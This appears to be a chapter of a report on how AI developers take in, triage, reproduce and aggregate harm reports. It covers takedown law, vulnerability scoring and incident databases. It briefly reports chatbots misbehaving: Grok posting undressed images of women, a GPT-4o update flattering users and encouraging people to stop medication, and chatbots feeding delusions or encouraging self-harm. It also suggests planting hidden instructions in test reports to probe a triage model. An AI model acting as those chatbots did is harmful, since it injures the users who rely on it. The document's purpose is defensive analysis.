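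YouTube restricts its more powerful tools to approved users. Its public form attracts attempted abuse at over ten times the rate of those tools, but a mistake by an approved user can do more damage. A news channel once submitted public-domain footage of a Mars rover to Content ID, which then made claims against everyone who had used the footage, including NASA. If an AI developer added a topic filter because of one bad complaint, the filter would likewise affect everyone who asked about that topic.

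### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act applies notice and takedown to intimate images that someone publishes without the consent of the person shown, including realistic fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to accept removal requests. A valid request is in writing and contains:

- the signature of the person shown or of someone acting for them;
- enough information to find the image;
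- a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the person did not consent, with any relevant details;
- contact details.

The platform has 48 hours to remove the image, and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator, enforces these duties. FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a September alert, directs people to a complaints site if a platform hasn't removed the image or responded within 48 hours. The FTC also scheduled a December event about the Act for librarians, whom it calls a trusted source of information in their communities (FTC's *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026)).

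Complaints to the FTC will mostly reveal platforms that do too little, because a person whose lawful picture was removed has no reason to use a site for reporting images that are still up. To judge the Act, the FTC would also need to know how many requests each platform received, how long removals took and what share of requests proved false.

The Act's safeguards against false requests are weaker than those in copyright law. It has no counter-notice procedure and no specific penalty for lying in a request. It protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if publishing the image was lawful. A platform has only two days to act on a valid request and faces FTC enforcement if it doesn't, so removal is again the safe choice.

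The case for quick removal is stronger for intimate images than for copyrighted work. People can save and repost an intimate image within hours, and taking down the original later doesn't remove the copies. If a platform removes an image by mistake, it can usually restore it.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 requests, 60 of them false, which is about the rate of abuse on YouTube's public form. (The rate for intimate images could be quite different.) If the platform hides every image immediately and a person reviews each case within a day, it spares 940 victims a day of exposure and wrongly hides 60 lawful images for a day. Waiting for the review would be better only if a day's wrongful removal did more than about 16 times as much harm as a day's exposure. That might be true of images such as a newspaper's photograph of a protest, and a platform could have a person quickly check those before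 hiding them, but it is unlikely to be true of most private pictures.

This calculation assumes that the review happens. Without it, the 60 lawful images stay down, and anyone who wants to remove an adult performer's work or an embarrassing photograph learns that false requests succeed. Platforms should therefore add their own counter-notice. The uploader would explain why the image is lawful, a human reviewer would decide within a few days, and neither side would receive the other's address. Platforms could also limit senders whose requests have repeatedly proved false, without demanding identity documents from every victim.

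### Image generators

Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, shows the limits of removing images one at a time. In early 2026, users replied to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress the women, and it publicly posted altered pictures. The Take It Down Act's removal duties did not yet apply, but they would have been little help with many of these pictures anyway, because the Act covers nudity and sexual acts and some of the pictures showed women in bikinis.

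Even when an image is covered, the generator can make another in seconds. Suppose 20 new fakes of a woman appear each day, she reports each one immediately, and the platform removes it 48 hours later. About 40 fakes are then online at any time, even though the platform meets every deadline. Removing each one after 12 hours would reduce this to about 10. If the developer instead blocked 95% of the edits, one new fake would appear each day and about two would be online, even if removal still took 48 hours.

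Matching known copies doesn't solve this problem. Urban and colleagues explain that hash-matching finds only exact copies of a file, while more expensive "fingerprinting" can recognise altered copies. A new fake with a different pose and background may match nothing the platform has seen.

A valid notice about an AI-made image should therefore lead to two actions. The platform removes the image, and the developer tests the safeguard that should have prevented it:

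1. Staff check the logs, or any hidden mark in the file, to find out whether the company's own model made the image.
2. They find the instruction that produced it and run it again, with variations, on pictures of consenting adults or invented people. They never use the victim's photograph.
3. They record how often the model complies, and how often it refuses harmless edits such as changing the colour of a coat.
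4. If the safeguard fails too often, they strengthen it or switch the feature off, and then repeat the test.

X could do all of this for Grok because the same business controls the model and the network. A platform that hosts fakes made with another company's model can remove them and pass the evidence to that model's developer. Generating sexual images of children as a test would usually be a crime, so staff would have to test the filter for them with image generation switched off.

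The extra work should be manageable, since one round of tests covers every notice about the same weakness. Testing also protects against false notices, because someone who files one may get a lawful picture removed but can't get the safeguard changed unless the tests find a real weakness.

Requests to block a topic don't have this protection. A businessman might ask a developer to stop its chatbot from repeating a newspaper's fraud allegations. Staff can easily confirm that the chatbot repeats them, but testing it won't show whether the allegations are true. The developer should ask him for evidence or a court order before it changes what the chatbot tells everyone else.

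## Triage: deciding what a person reads first

An AI developer may receive a businessman's demand, a parent's plea and a researcher's jailbreak report in the same minute, and must decide which one a person reads first. The developer needs a written procedure for this. Without one, each reviewer will follow their own, and will probably change it when 38,000 reports are waiting.

CERT/CC is an American centre that helps reporters and software makers coordinate repairs. Its paper *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination* describes how it sorts incoming reports. The centre declines each report, tracks it without acting, or acts on it. It normally declines if nobody has contacted the software's maker yet. An AI developer can't decline reports about its own system for that reason, because it is the maker.

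### A procedure in seven steps

1. Acknowledge the report. Software sends a case number and a realistic waiting time.
2. Check for immediate danger. If the reporter ticks "yes" or software detects a warning sign, a person takes a one-minute look. If the danger seems real, that person acts or escalates at once.
3. Merge duplicates. Software groups reports that seem to describe the same fault, and a reviewer confirms the group. Everyone keeps their own case number.
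4. Score the case, to set its place in the queue.
5. Reproduce the fault, if it is the kind that can recur.
6. Assign the case to one named person, with a deadline and the authority to act.
7. Close it with a reason, and tell the reporter what new information would reopen it.

The danger check comes before merging because one of 500 people reporting the same wrong dose may add that her father is unconscious. If software merged the reports first, a reviewer could miss her message in the group. The check takes only 40 hours a week, or one reviewer's time, if a fifth of 12,000 weekly reports need the one-minute look.

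The procedure has no separate step for throwing out reports that don't seem credible. CERT/CC's *Report Credibility* tells analysts to presume that a report is credible and look for reasons to doubt it, since some extra work on a bad report is better than rejecting a good one. Its reasons for doubt include vagueness about the product's version, misused technical terms, exaggerated impact and a rambling story. These are sensible signs in a researcher's flaw report, but a frightened parent also writes this way, so a developer should apply them only in the researchers' queue. Poor grammar shouldn't count against a report in any queue. CERT/CC deliberately leaves it off the list because many reporters write in a foreign language.

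CERT/CC also separates the flaw from claims about its impact. A reporter who says that a chatbot "will kill thousands" may have found a real flaw even if that number is wrong.

A developer should distinguish closing a case from postponing it. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* defines "defer" as not acting at present, and suggests that many companies will want to resolve deferred flaws eventually, perhaps within 90 days. CERT/CC also wants software makers to tell reporters when they accept or defer a report. A person who knows their report has been postponed until March can at least look for help elsewhere.

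### A score and four reports

A simple score could give each report 0 to 3 points on four questions and add them up:

| Points | Severity for the worst-affected person | People exposed | Time before harm | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nuisance | 1 | Over a month | Complete |
| 1 | Distress or a small loss | 2 to 100 | Within a month | With some effort |
| 2 | Injury, illness or a ruinous loss | 101 to 10,000 | Within a week | Partial |
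| 3 | Death or lasting disability | Over 10,000 | Within a day | None |

Suppose four reports arrive. A woman writes that her former partner is using the chatbot to write threats and is standing outside her flat. A researcher reports a jailbreak that draws out detailed information on biological threats. An accountant reports that the chatbot gives a tax deadline later than the real one, which is five days away. A mother says her son has nearly stopped sleeping and, after months of conversation with the chatbot, believes it has chosen him for a mission.

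| Report | Severity | People | Time | Reversibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man outside the flat | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Tax deadline | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Son's delusion | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The woman's report and the researcher's get the same score, although she needs help within minutes and an engineer needs to look at the jailbreak within days. The danger check should catch her report before anyone scores it.

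The son comes last, which is a worse mistake. Adding points lets a trivial harm rank high if it affects enough people. A report that a chatbot got a pop star's birthday wrong would score 6 (zero for severity and reversibility, 3 each for people and time) and go ahead of his. Multiplying the points would be no better, because the woman's zero for people exposed would make her total zero. A safer rule is to sort by severity first and use the total only to order reports of equal severity, which puts the son ahead of the tax deadline.

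His score also depends on a guess about how many people are exposed. The reviewer entered 0 because his mother knows of only one person. If the model encourages delusions in many users, the right entry is 3 and the total is 8. The reviewer should record "unknown" and a range of 5 to 8, and have someone check how common the behaviour is.

### How software security ranks its flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3, an analyst chooses values for eight properties, such as whether the attacker needs a password and how much private data the attack exposes. A fixed formula converts these values into a base score, and a score of 9.0 or above is rated critical.

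According to FIRST's current specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the CVSS base score assumes the highest severity for current threats and for the user's own systems until someone supplies better information. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends supplying it. But NIST provides only base scores in its National Vulnerability Database, and most organisations focus on those, according to Synack's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*. Over half of the more than 25,000 flaws disclosed in 2022 had a high or critical base score, the top two ratings, so sorting by base score alone does little to show which flaws to handle first.

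This matters more as volume grows. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) reports that CVE disclosures passed 100,000 by mid-November. Abdullahi argues that security teams also need to know whether attackers are using a flaw, which systems it exposes and how an attack would affect the business.

CVSS also suits many AI harms poorly because its version 3 base score rates impact on data and systems rather than on people. When the pharmacy assistant told a man to double his dose, it leaked no data, damaged no files and stayed online, so the failure's base score would probably be zero.

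The main alternative is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the score with a decision tree. In the version by CISA (2022), the American cybersecurity agency, an analyst answers four questions about a flaw:

- Are attackers using it, is there only a public demonstration, or neither?
- Can attackers automate it?
- Does it give them partial or total control?
- Is the effect on essential services and public well-being low, medium or high?

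The answers lead to one of four decisions. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means fixing it sooner and involving supervisors, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders. Of the 36 possible combinations of answers, 18 lead to Track, 4 to Track*, 10 to Attend and 4 to Act. A tree like this keeps the most urgent group small, and a reviewer can explain any decision by listing four answers. CERT/CC wants non-experts to be able to understand every decision, and wants each one to be dated because the facts change.

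However, all four routes to Act require evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. If an AI developer copied the tree, a jailbreak for biological threats could not reach Act until someone had used it. CISA's definitions would also underrate the harm to the people in the earlier examples. The guide classes physical harm as "irreversible" only if several deaths or the loss of a physical system are likely, so the danger to one woman doesn't qualify. Psychological harm counts only if it is widespread, and the guide never classes it as irreversible. These definitions are reasonable for governments and critical infrastructure, for which CISA wrote them. An AI developer could keep the tree but would need to rewrite the questions.

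CISA handles missing facts differently from CVSS. It has no "unknown" option and tells analysts to make the most reasonable assumption based on past events. It acknowledges that this requires reliable historical evidence. Such evidence is harder to find for a delusion that a chatbot encouraged than for a software flaw.

The answers can determine deadlines. In June, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let lower-risk ones wait. Garrity, writing for the security firm VulnCheck, notes that the timelines use SSVC. From 7 December 2026, an agency has three days to fix a flaw if it is on a publicly exposed system, attackers are known to use it, they can automate the attack, and it gives them total control. The agency also has to check whether someone has already broken in. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm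 Wiley Rein calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and objects that the guidance doesn't cover flaws with no patch. AI developers will often have no patch, since retraining a model can take much longer than three days. They should have one deadline for containing the harm, for example by switching off a feature, and a later one for the repair.

### What NIST stopped analysing

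NIST's database shows what happens when even a good ranking leaves too much work. Its analysts already had a backlog, and submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year earlier, according to NIST. Since 15 April, its analysts have given priority to only three groups, which NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* defines:

- flaws in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used, which NIST aims to analyse within one business day of their listing;
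- flaws in software that the federal government uses;
- flaws in critical software, such as programs that run with special privileges or control access to data.

Everything else still appears in the database, marked "lowest priority".

These criteria save NIST scarce time because an analyst can look up a product or a catalogue entry without first working out how bad the flaw is. The rule for known attacks has also worked. NIST says it always put flaws from CISA's catalogue first, so its backlog contains none of them. An AI developer could use equally simple criteria, such as whether the person at risk is a child, whether the harm is ongoing, and whether the model is connected to medical or financial systems.

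But the criteria also determine whose problems come first. A small clinic that relies on software the government doesn't use will have to wait or find the address for sending a request. An AI developer would be doing the equivalent if it put large business customers ahead of the public, and it should have to say so openly.

| Scheme | What decides the rank | Result | If facts are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
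| CVSS base score | Ease of attack and technical damage | 0 to 10 | Assume the worst about threats and systems |
| CISA's tree | Known attacks, automation, control, wider effects | One of four decisions | Assume what past events suggest |
| NIST's criteria | Known attacks, federal use, critical software | Analyse first, or lowest priority | Wait, unless someone asks for a review |

NIST hopes for more help from automation. In August it published 30 questions about modernising the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and asked for ideas on making it "continuous, contextual, and automated" (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Replies were due by 13 October.

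### Reproducing a fault that comes and goes

Suppose a customer reports that a pharmacy's AI assistant wrongly said two medicines were safe to take together. A reviewer asks the assistant the same question ten times, gets ten correct answers and closes the case.

If the bad answer appears with probability *p* on each run, one run misses it with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, *n* of them all miss it with probability:

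(1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has probability *p* of producing the bad answer, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent tries is (1 − p)^n. For the reviewer to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that must be no more than 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when *p* is small.

| How often the bad answer appears | Chance that ten runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
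|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Ten correct answers are therefore weak evidence against a 1% fault. If the reviewer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the customer has found a 1% fault, and that otherwise there is no fault, 20 clean runs lower that chance only to 45%. After 300 clean runs, it is about 5%.

A computer can run a prompt 300 times in minutes, and software can do most of the work of judging the answers. If the software recognises only 80% of bad answers, a fault that occurs in 1% of runs will show up in only 0.8% of them, and the reviewer will need 373 runs instead of 299 for the same chance of catching it. If the software also wrongly flags 1% of good answers, it will produce about three false alarms in 300 runs, so a person should read whatever it flags.

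More runs don't help if the conditions are wrong. The model's answer may depend on the pharmacy's instructions and on any other medicines the customer mentioned earlier in the chat. A reviewer who types only the question into a new chat leaves these out, and may not see the failure even in 3,000 runs. Staff should instead replay the logged conversation, with the pharmacy's instructions, on the version of the model the customer used.

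"Could not reproduce" might therefore mean that the report was false, the reviewer made too few runs or used the wrong set-up, or an update has since removed the fault. Only the first of these means there was nothing to investigate. If the logs contain the bad answer, the developer already knows it happened, and reproducing it only helps to estimate how often it does. The reviewer could write "not seen in 300 runs on this version with the pharmacy's instructions" and keep the report on file, so that a second one like it would carry more weight.

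When the fault appears, staff should search the logs for other customers who received the same advice. This is equivalent to CISA's order to check for earlier break-ins, and it may be the only way to warn people who don't know the advice was wrong.

### How well language models sort reports

A developer that receives thousands of reports a week will want a language model to score them. The most detailed independent test of this comes from security. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) gave eight language models 240 bug bounty reports from the Huntr platform and compared their CVSS severity scores with those that the software's maker and the reporter had agreed on.

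The best models, using the best prompting method, assigned the correct severity level to 49.6% of reports. Labeling every report "medium" would have been correct for 39.2%. Extra training on similar reports raised one small model's accuracy to 56.3%, but that figure is probably too high because Feng and colleagues chose the model's settings using the same 240 reports they tested it on.

The models mostly erred by scoring reports too high, which happened to between 45% and 91% of reports, depending on the model and the prompt. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. But one small model rated only two reports as critical, so it missed at least 41 of the 43 that were.

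The wording of reports caused some of these errors. One reporter had found a way to overwrite files and mentioned what an attacker could do next. The flaw itself exposed no private data, but every model that gave a usable rating scored the loss of confidentiality as high. Feng and colleagues found that the models treated phrases like "could lead to" as evidence that the worst had happened, and tended to assume the worst plausible case when a report left out details.

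All eight models are now old, and the accuracy figures are out of date. Feng and colleagues tried newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5, on only four reports. Opus 5.5, which had a calculator program and the CVSS specification, made no arithmetic errors. But when a reporter showed that a website let people change an account's email address without a password, it inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and gave a score of 6.1. The score fell to 4.2 after another copy of the model rewrote the report to separate evidence from claims. An earlier rewrite, which stated outright that nobody had claimed a takeover, lowered the score to 2.4 and the severity from medium to low, although the facts were the same.

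Nobody in this experiment was trying to fool the model. Someone who wants attention, or wants a rival's report ignored, can choose words much more carefully. A polished report also no longer suggests a careful author. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, a 2026 survey, describes the bottleneck as telling whether a well-structured report is about a real flaw.

The human scores were not a reliable standard either. Huntr's published scores and those in NIST's database differed on three of the four reports. For the email flaw, Huntr's score was 8.1 and NIST's was 3.5. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be defensible, and the 49.6% figure doesn't show how many.

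Triage software can have high overall accuracy and still be useless. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) draws on 9,942 public HackerOne reports, of which 8,542 were valid. Software that accepted all of them would be 86% accurate but catch no invalid reports. In curl's 2025 queue, software that rejected everything would have been over 95% accurate but missed every vulnerability. HackerOne claims its filters roughly halved the share of invalid submissions, but that figure describes only the reports that got through and doesn't show how many valid ones the filters turned away.

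These results come from security reports, which usually include a technical demonstration. A complaint about a stalker or a delusion has nothing similar for the model to check, so a developer should measure its own system on its own reports before relying on it. It can also limit the damage from mistakes:

- Software may move a report up the queue, but only a person may close one.
- The model picks the value for each question, and ordinary code works out the total.
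- The form has separate boxes for what happened and what the reporter fears could happen.
- Staff regularly submit pairs of test reports with the same facts but a different tone, length or standard of English, and some with hidden instructions to the model. If the scores differ much, the model is responding to the wording.

A bias towards high scores is tolerable up to a point. In the earlier example of a week with 24,000 reports, suppose software catches 95% of the urgent ones and wrongly flags a fifth of the rest. Urgent reports would then wait about 17 minutes instead of 11. But once about 60% of that week's reports are labelled urgent, urgent reports start to pile up too.

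### Checking the rejected reports

A developer can estimate how many serious reports it misses by rereading some of the reports it rejected. Suppose it rejected 9,000 reports last month. Staff draw 300 at random and give them to reviewers who don't know the earlier verdicts, and the reviewers find three serious ones. That is 1%, so the best estimate is that 90 of the 9,000 were serious.

Three cases are too few for a precise estimate. The standard exact method gives a 95% interval from 0.2% to 2.9%, or between about 19 and 260 missed reports in the whole pile. At the lower rate, a sample would contain three or more serious reports only 2.5% of the time, and at the higher rate it would contain three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

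To judge triage as a whole, the developer has to compare the number of serious reports triage missed with the number it caught. If triage correctly escalated 510 serious reports in the same month and missed an estimated 90, it caught about 85% of them (510 out of 600). The true figure could be anywhere from 66% to 96%.

At ten minutes per report, auditing 300 reports takes 50 hours. Rereading 1,200 would take 200 hours and, if 12 turned out to be serious, would narrow the range to roughly 50 to 160. A small audit every month is probably better than a large one every year, because the people behind the missed reports may still need help. Even if a sample of 300 contained no serious reports, there could still be up to 90 in the pile.

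The sample should include reports that software merged or postponed, since urgent messages can get lost among those too. Two people should read each sampled report separately, and a third should settle disagreements. A person's decision isn't always safer than the software's, as the stalking lawsuit suggests.

### What to publish and what to settle before a surge

Outsiders can't inspect private reports, so they need figures that would reveal a failing channel. An AI developer should publish at least these:

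- how many reports arrived through each entrance, and how many no person read;
- how long urgent reports waited for a person, for the typical case and for the slowest 5%;
- the age of the oldest unread report;
- the estimated number of serious reports missed, with the interval and the sample size;
- how many cases it closed for each reason, and the number of test runs behind each "not seen";
- how many closed cases it reopened, and how many of those decisions it changed.

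The slowest 5% matter because the average wait can be short even when a few people wait for weeks. Measuring only the number of closed cases would be worse, since a team can raise that number by reading less.

The developer should also decide in advance what it will do when reports double. NIST announced its new criteria on the day they took effect, more than two years after its backlog began. People who write rules during a crisis are tired and may be tempted to cut whatever is least visible from outside, such as the audits.

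The rules could start automatically, for example when utilisation stays above 90% for two days or an urgent report goes unread for half an hour. A named manager could start them sooner. Reports with a severity of 0 or 1 would then move to a "not scheduled" list, and their senders would get a message with a date for the next review. The danger check and the monthly audit would continue, and software would get no new power to close cases. The rules should also set when normal service resumes and the order in which staff go back through the list.

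A team of 60 that receives 24,000 reports a week would put about 9,600 of them on the list. Rereading a random 300 of those would take 2% of the team's time. If several turned out to be serious, the manager would know within days that the cut-off was in the wrong place.

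## Combining reports: incident databases and statistical warning signs

A mother whose son believes a chatbot has chosen him for a mission can't know whether other families have seen the same thing, and neither can a reviewer who reads only her report. Her son might have become ill without the chatbot, and a few hundred test runs won't recreate months of conversation. Suppose the developer normally gets four reports a week about delusions, and one week it gets 12. If reports arrive independently, chance alone would produce 12 or more about once in 1,100 weeks. That is a good reason to look for what changed, even though none of the reports proves anything on its own.

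In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and people began posting examples of the chatbot flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging them to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, suggest that Twitter served as a way to aggregate these reports, because likes and reposts showed that many users had the same problem. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives with spiritual delusions that ChatGPT seemed to have fed for weeks. National magazines covered these as individual stories, and Dai and colleagues found no post from OpenAI that addressed them explicitly. They acknowledge that the flattery was also much easier to fix, since OpenAI could go back to the previous version.

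A developer has to combine user reports itself to detect a fault that affects a few hundred speakers of one language. Such a fault doesn't produce the funny screenshots that draw public attention to a problem like chatbot flattery.

An organization that stores reports together also has to look for patterns in them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from patterns in these complaints, although academic researchers have found worrying patterns in them. An AI developer could likewise answer every report and never notice that 40 of them describe the same fault.

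### Three public collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive run by a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Contributors send in news articles, court filings and social media posts, and human editors decide how to handle them. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules. An incident must be a specific event that probably wouldn't have happened in the same way without the AI system, and it must involve harm or a near miss beyond ordinary inconvenience. Editors give each event a number, a description of about 500 characters, and tags for the system, its developer, the organisation or person using it, and those harmed. They file later articles and lawsuits about the same event under the existing number.

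A study that reports a pattern without identifying events counts as an "issue" rather than an incident. A survey that found chatbots had harmed thousands of people might therefore add no incidents.

The OECD's monitor relies on software. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it works in five steps:

1. A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups those about the same event and picks out events related to AI, about 1,000 a day.
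2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the most common label decides how the event counts.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and details from three articles.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether to merge the new event with any of them.

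The third collection, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, uses language models to sort the AIID's reports along five classification schemes. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers. The tracker fills a gap that Sidhu and colleagues point out: the AIID hosts several schemes but has applied none of them to all its incidents. Because the tracker adds no new events, a trend that appears in both collections counts as only one piece of evidence.

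| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Submissions, mostly news articles | News service | The AIID's reports |
| Who classifies | Human editors | Language models | Language models |
| Size in late 2026 | Newest incident number 1828 | About 19,565 incidents and hazards | Depends on the AIID |
| Usual delay | Days to months, sometimes years | One to four days | Longer than the AIID's |

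The AIID's incident numbers can be used to track the pace of additions but not to count incidents, because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates. The database added 108 numbers from November 2025 to January 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 from May to July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*, August edition).

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on a small group of contributors. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of its 5,866 submissions, mostly after happening to read about an incident. Editing also takes time. One editor told the AIID that finding out when a harm first occurred and who developed the system can be slow.

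The delay between an incident and its entry in the AIID varies widely. A self-driving bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on 9 November 2026, and the AIID had an entry within about a week. Another entry from the same week concerns a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software. The scam began in 2022, and prosecutors charged 57 people in early September.

### What the collections miss or count twice

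Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm and recognise that AI played a part. A record has to survive and reach someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If half of all harms got through each of these six filters, fewer than 2% would reach the database. A shocking answer from an American chatbot gets through easily, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear in the database.

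News coverage also shifts with what is in fashion, so a type of harm may continue after it drops out of the news. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share, some a shrinking share, and some come and go.

Other entries record only what someone said about AI. On 2 December 2026, the hazards listed in OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included a warning by Elon Musk that AI could cause human extinction and a talk by the Greek prime minister to students about deepfakes. These may fit the definition of a hazard, but a chart of total entries will include them alongside actual events.

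Duplicates are a bigger problem for the OECD's monitor, because its software tends to treat an article that appears more than four days after an event as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

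Human editors avoid most duplicates but have to make judgments that others would make differently. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 of the AIID's incidents and found ambiguities that make some kinds of event inherently hard to index. The Taiwanese scam, which allegedly had over 20,000 victims, and the bus crash, which injured nobody, each count as one incident. Under the current rules, a large campaign can have its own entry alongside entries for particular events within it. Merging two company names can also raise a company's total without any new harm.

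The missing technical details matter most to a developer trying to fix something. News articles seldom identify the version of a model, and the AIID rightly tells editors not to guess. Many older entries don't name the system. Atherton and McGregor also warn that a product can keep its name for years while the technology behind it changes completely.

### Why a rising count may not mean rising danger

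None of these collections has a denominator, a count of the people or conversations that could have produced an incident. The OECD monitor grew from 14,530 entries around mid-2026 to about 19,565 in early December. The increase could reflect more dangerous systems, more use of the same systems, or more journalists writing about them.

Mengesha and colleagues identify four problems with raw counts and propose a remedy for each:

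- Analysts count different things under the same name. They should first write down exactly who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts and over what period.
- A system that does more harm looks the same as one that more people use. Analysts should estimate harm and exposure separately.
- People read missing data as an absence of harm. Analysts should grade their evidence, and decline to answer if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.
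- Totals depend on who reports. Analysts should compare two periods, because a bias that stays constant cancels out.

The last remedy works only if the bias is constant. Suppose cases double from 2,000 one year to 4,000 the next. If a database records 1% of them in both years, its count also doubles, from 20 to 40. But if growing press interest raises that share to 2% in the second year, the count quadruples to 80.

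In their main example, Mengesha and colleagues ask how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when American users seek support. The AIID had two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. To estimate exposure, they take OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and apply it to the estimated number of American users of all the main chatbots. They then estimate harm from OpenAI's own tests of how often its models gave an undesired answer, simplifying the rates to about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

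| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harm: conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | Down by nearly half |

They call this pattern "mitigating" because exposure rose while harm per conversation fell. If both had risen, they would call it "escalating". After allowing for rough uncertainty in their inputs, they estimate a 59% probability of "mitigating", 10% of "escalating", and 32% of no clear answer.

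The separation is worthwhile because, judging by the raw counts alone, chatbots would seem to have become six times as dangerous. But the improvement in the last row comes entirely from OpenAI's tests. Mengesha and colleagues multiplied exposure by the share of undesired answers, so dividing harm by exposure gives that same share. OpenAI ran the tests on deliberately challenging conversations, and nobody outside the company knows whether other chatbots improved at the same rate. An annual comparison can also miss a short episode. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for about a week, which would barely change a yearly total.

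### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators have a similar problem. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, but many cases go unreported, and the regulators often don't know how many people took the drug. One of their simplest tools, the proportional reporting ratio, uses only the reports. It compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular side effect with the same share for other drugs.

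An AI developer can do this with versions of a model. Suppose it has 11,000 reports:

| | Mention encouragement of self-harm | Mention something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Other versions | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The ratio is:

(30 / 1,000) / (50 / 10,000) = 3% / 0.5% = 6

Encouragement of self-harm therefore makes up six times as large a share of the reports on the new version. The 95% confidence interval is 3.8 to 9.4, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A common screen in drug safety requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a statistical test that makes chance unlikely. This example passes easily, and the developer should open an inquiry the same day.

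The ratio compares self-harm reports as a share of all reports, so it does not justify announcing that the new version is six times as dangerous. If ten million people used the new version and ten million used the others, the new version drew three self-harm reports per million users and the others drew five. The new version's ratio is high because it fixed most of the ordinary faults, such as wrong dates and broken links, which leaves self-harm reports as a larger share of its complaints.

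The opposite is just as possible. If only one million people had used the new version, it would have drawn 30 self-harm reports per million users, while the others would still have drawn five, and a ratio of 6 would match the difference exactly. The developer can't distinguish these cases using the reports alone. Even if it knew the number of users, it could calculate only the rate of reports, which depends on how many harmed people write in and how many of the reports are accurate.

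### Testing while reports arrive

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, ask whether some groups of people suffer more harm from a system than others. They assume that the analyst knows what share of the system's users each group makes up, written μ⁰, and compare it with the group's share of the reports, μ. For each group, the test starts from the hypothesis that

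μ ≤ βμ⁰

and raises an alarm when the reports contradict it strongly enough. The analyst chooses β. If β is 2, a group with 10% of the users has to send clearly more than 20% of the reports.

A group can send more reports because it suffers more harm or because its members are quicker to report:

μ/μ⁰ = relative risk × relative readiness to report

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative readiness is the group's number of reports per case of harm, divided by the average number. If the analyst assumes that relative readiness is at most *b*, an alarm at β means that the relative risk is at least β/*b*. For example, if no group over-reports by more than 25% (*b* = 1.25) and the test raises an alarm at β = 1.75, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

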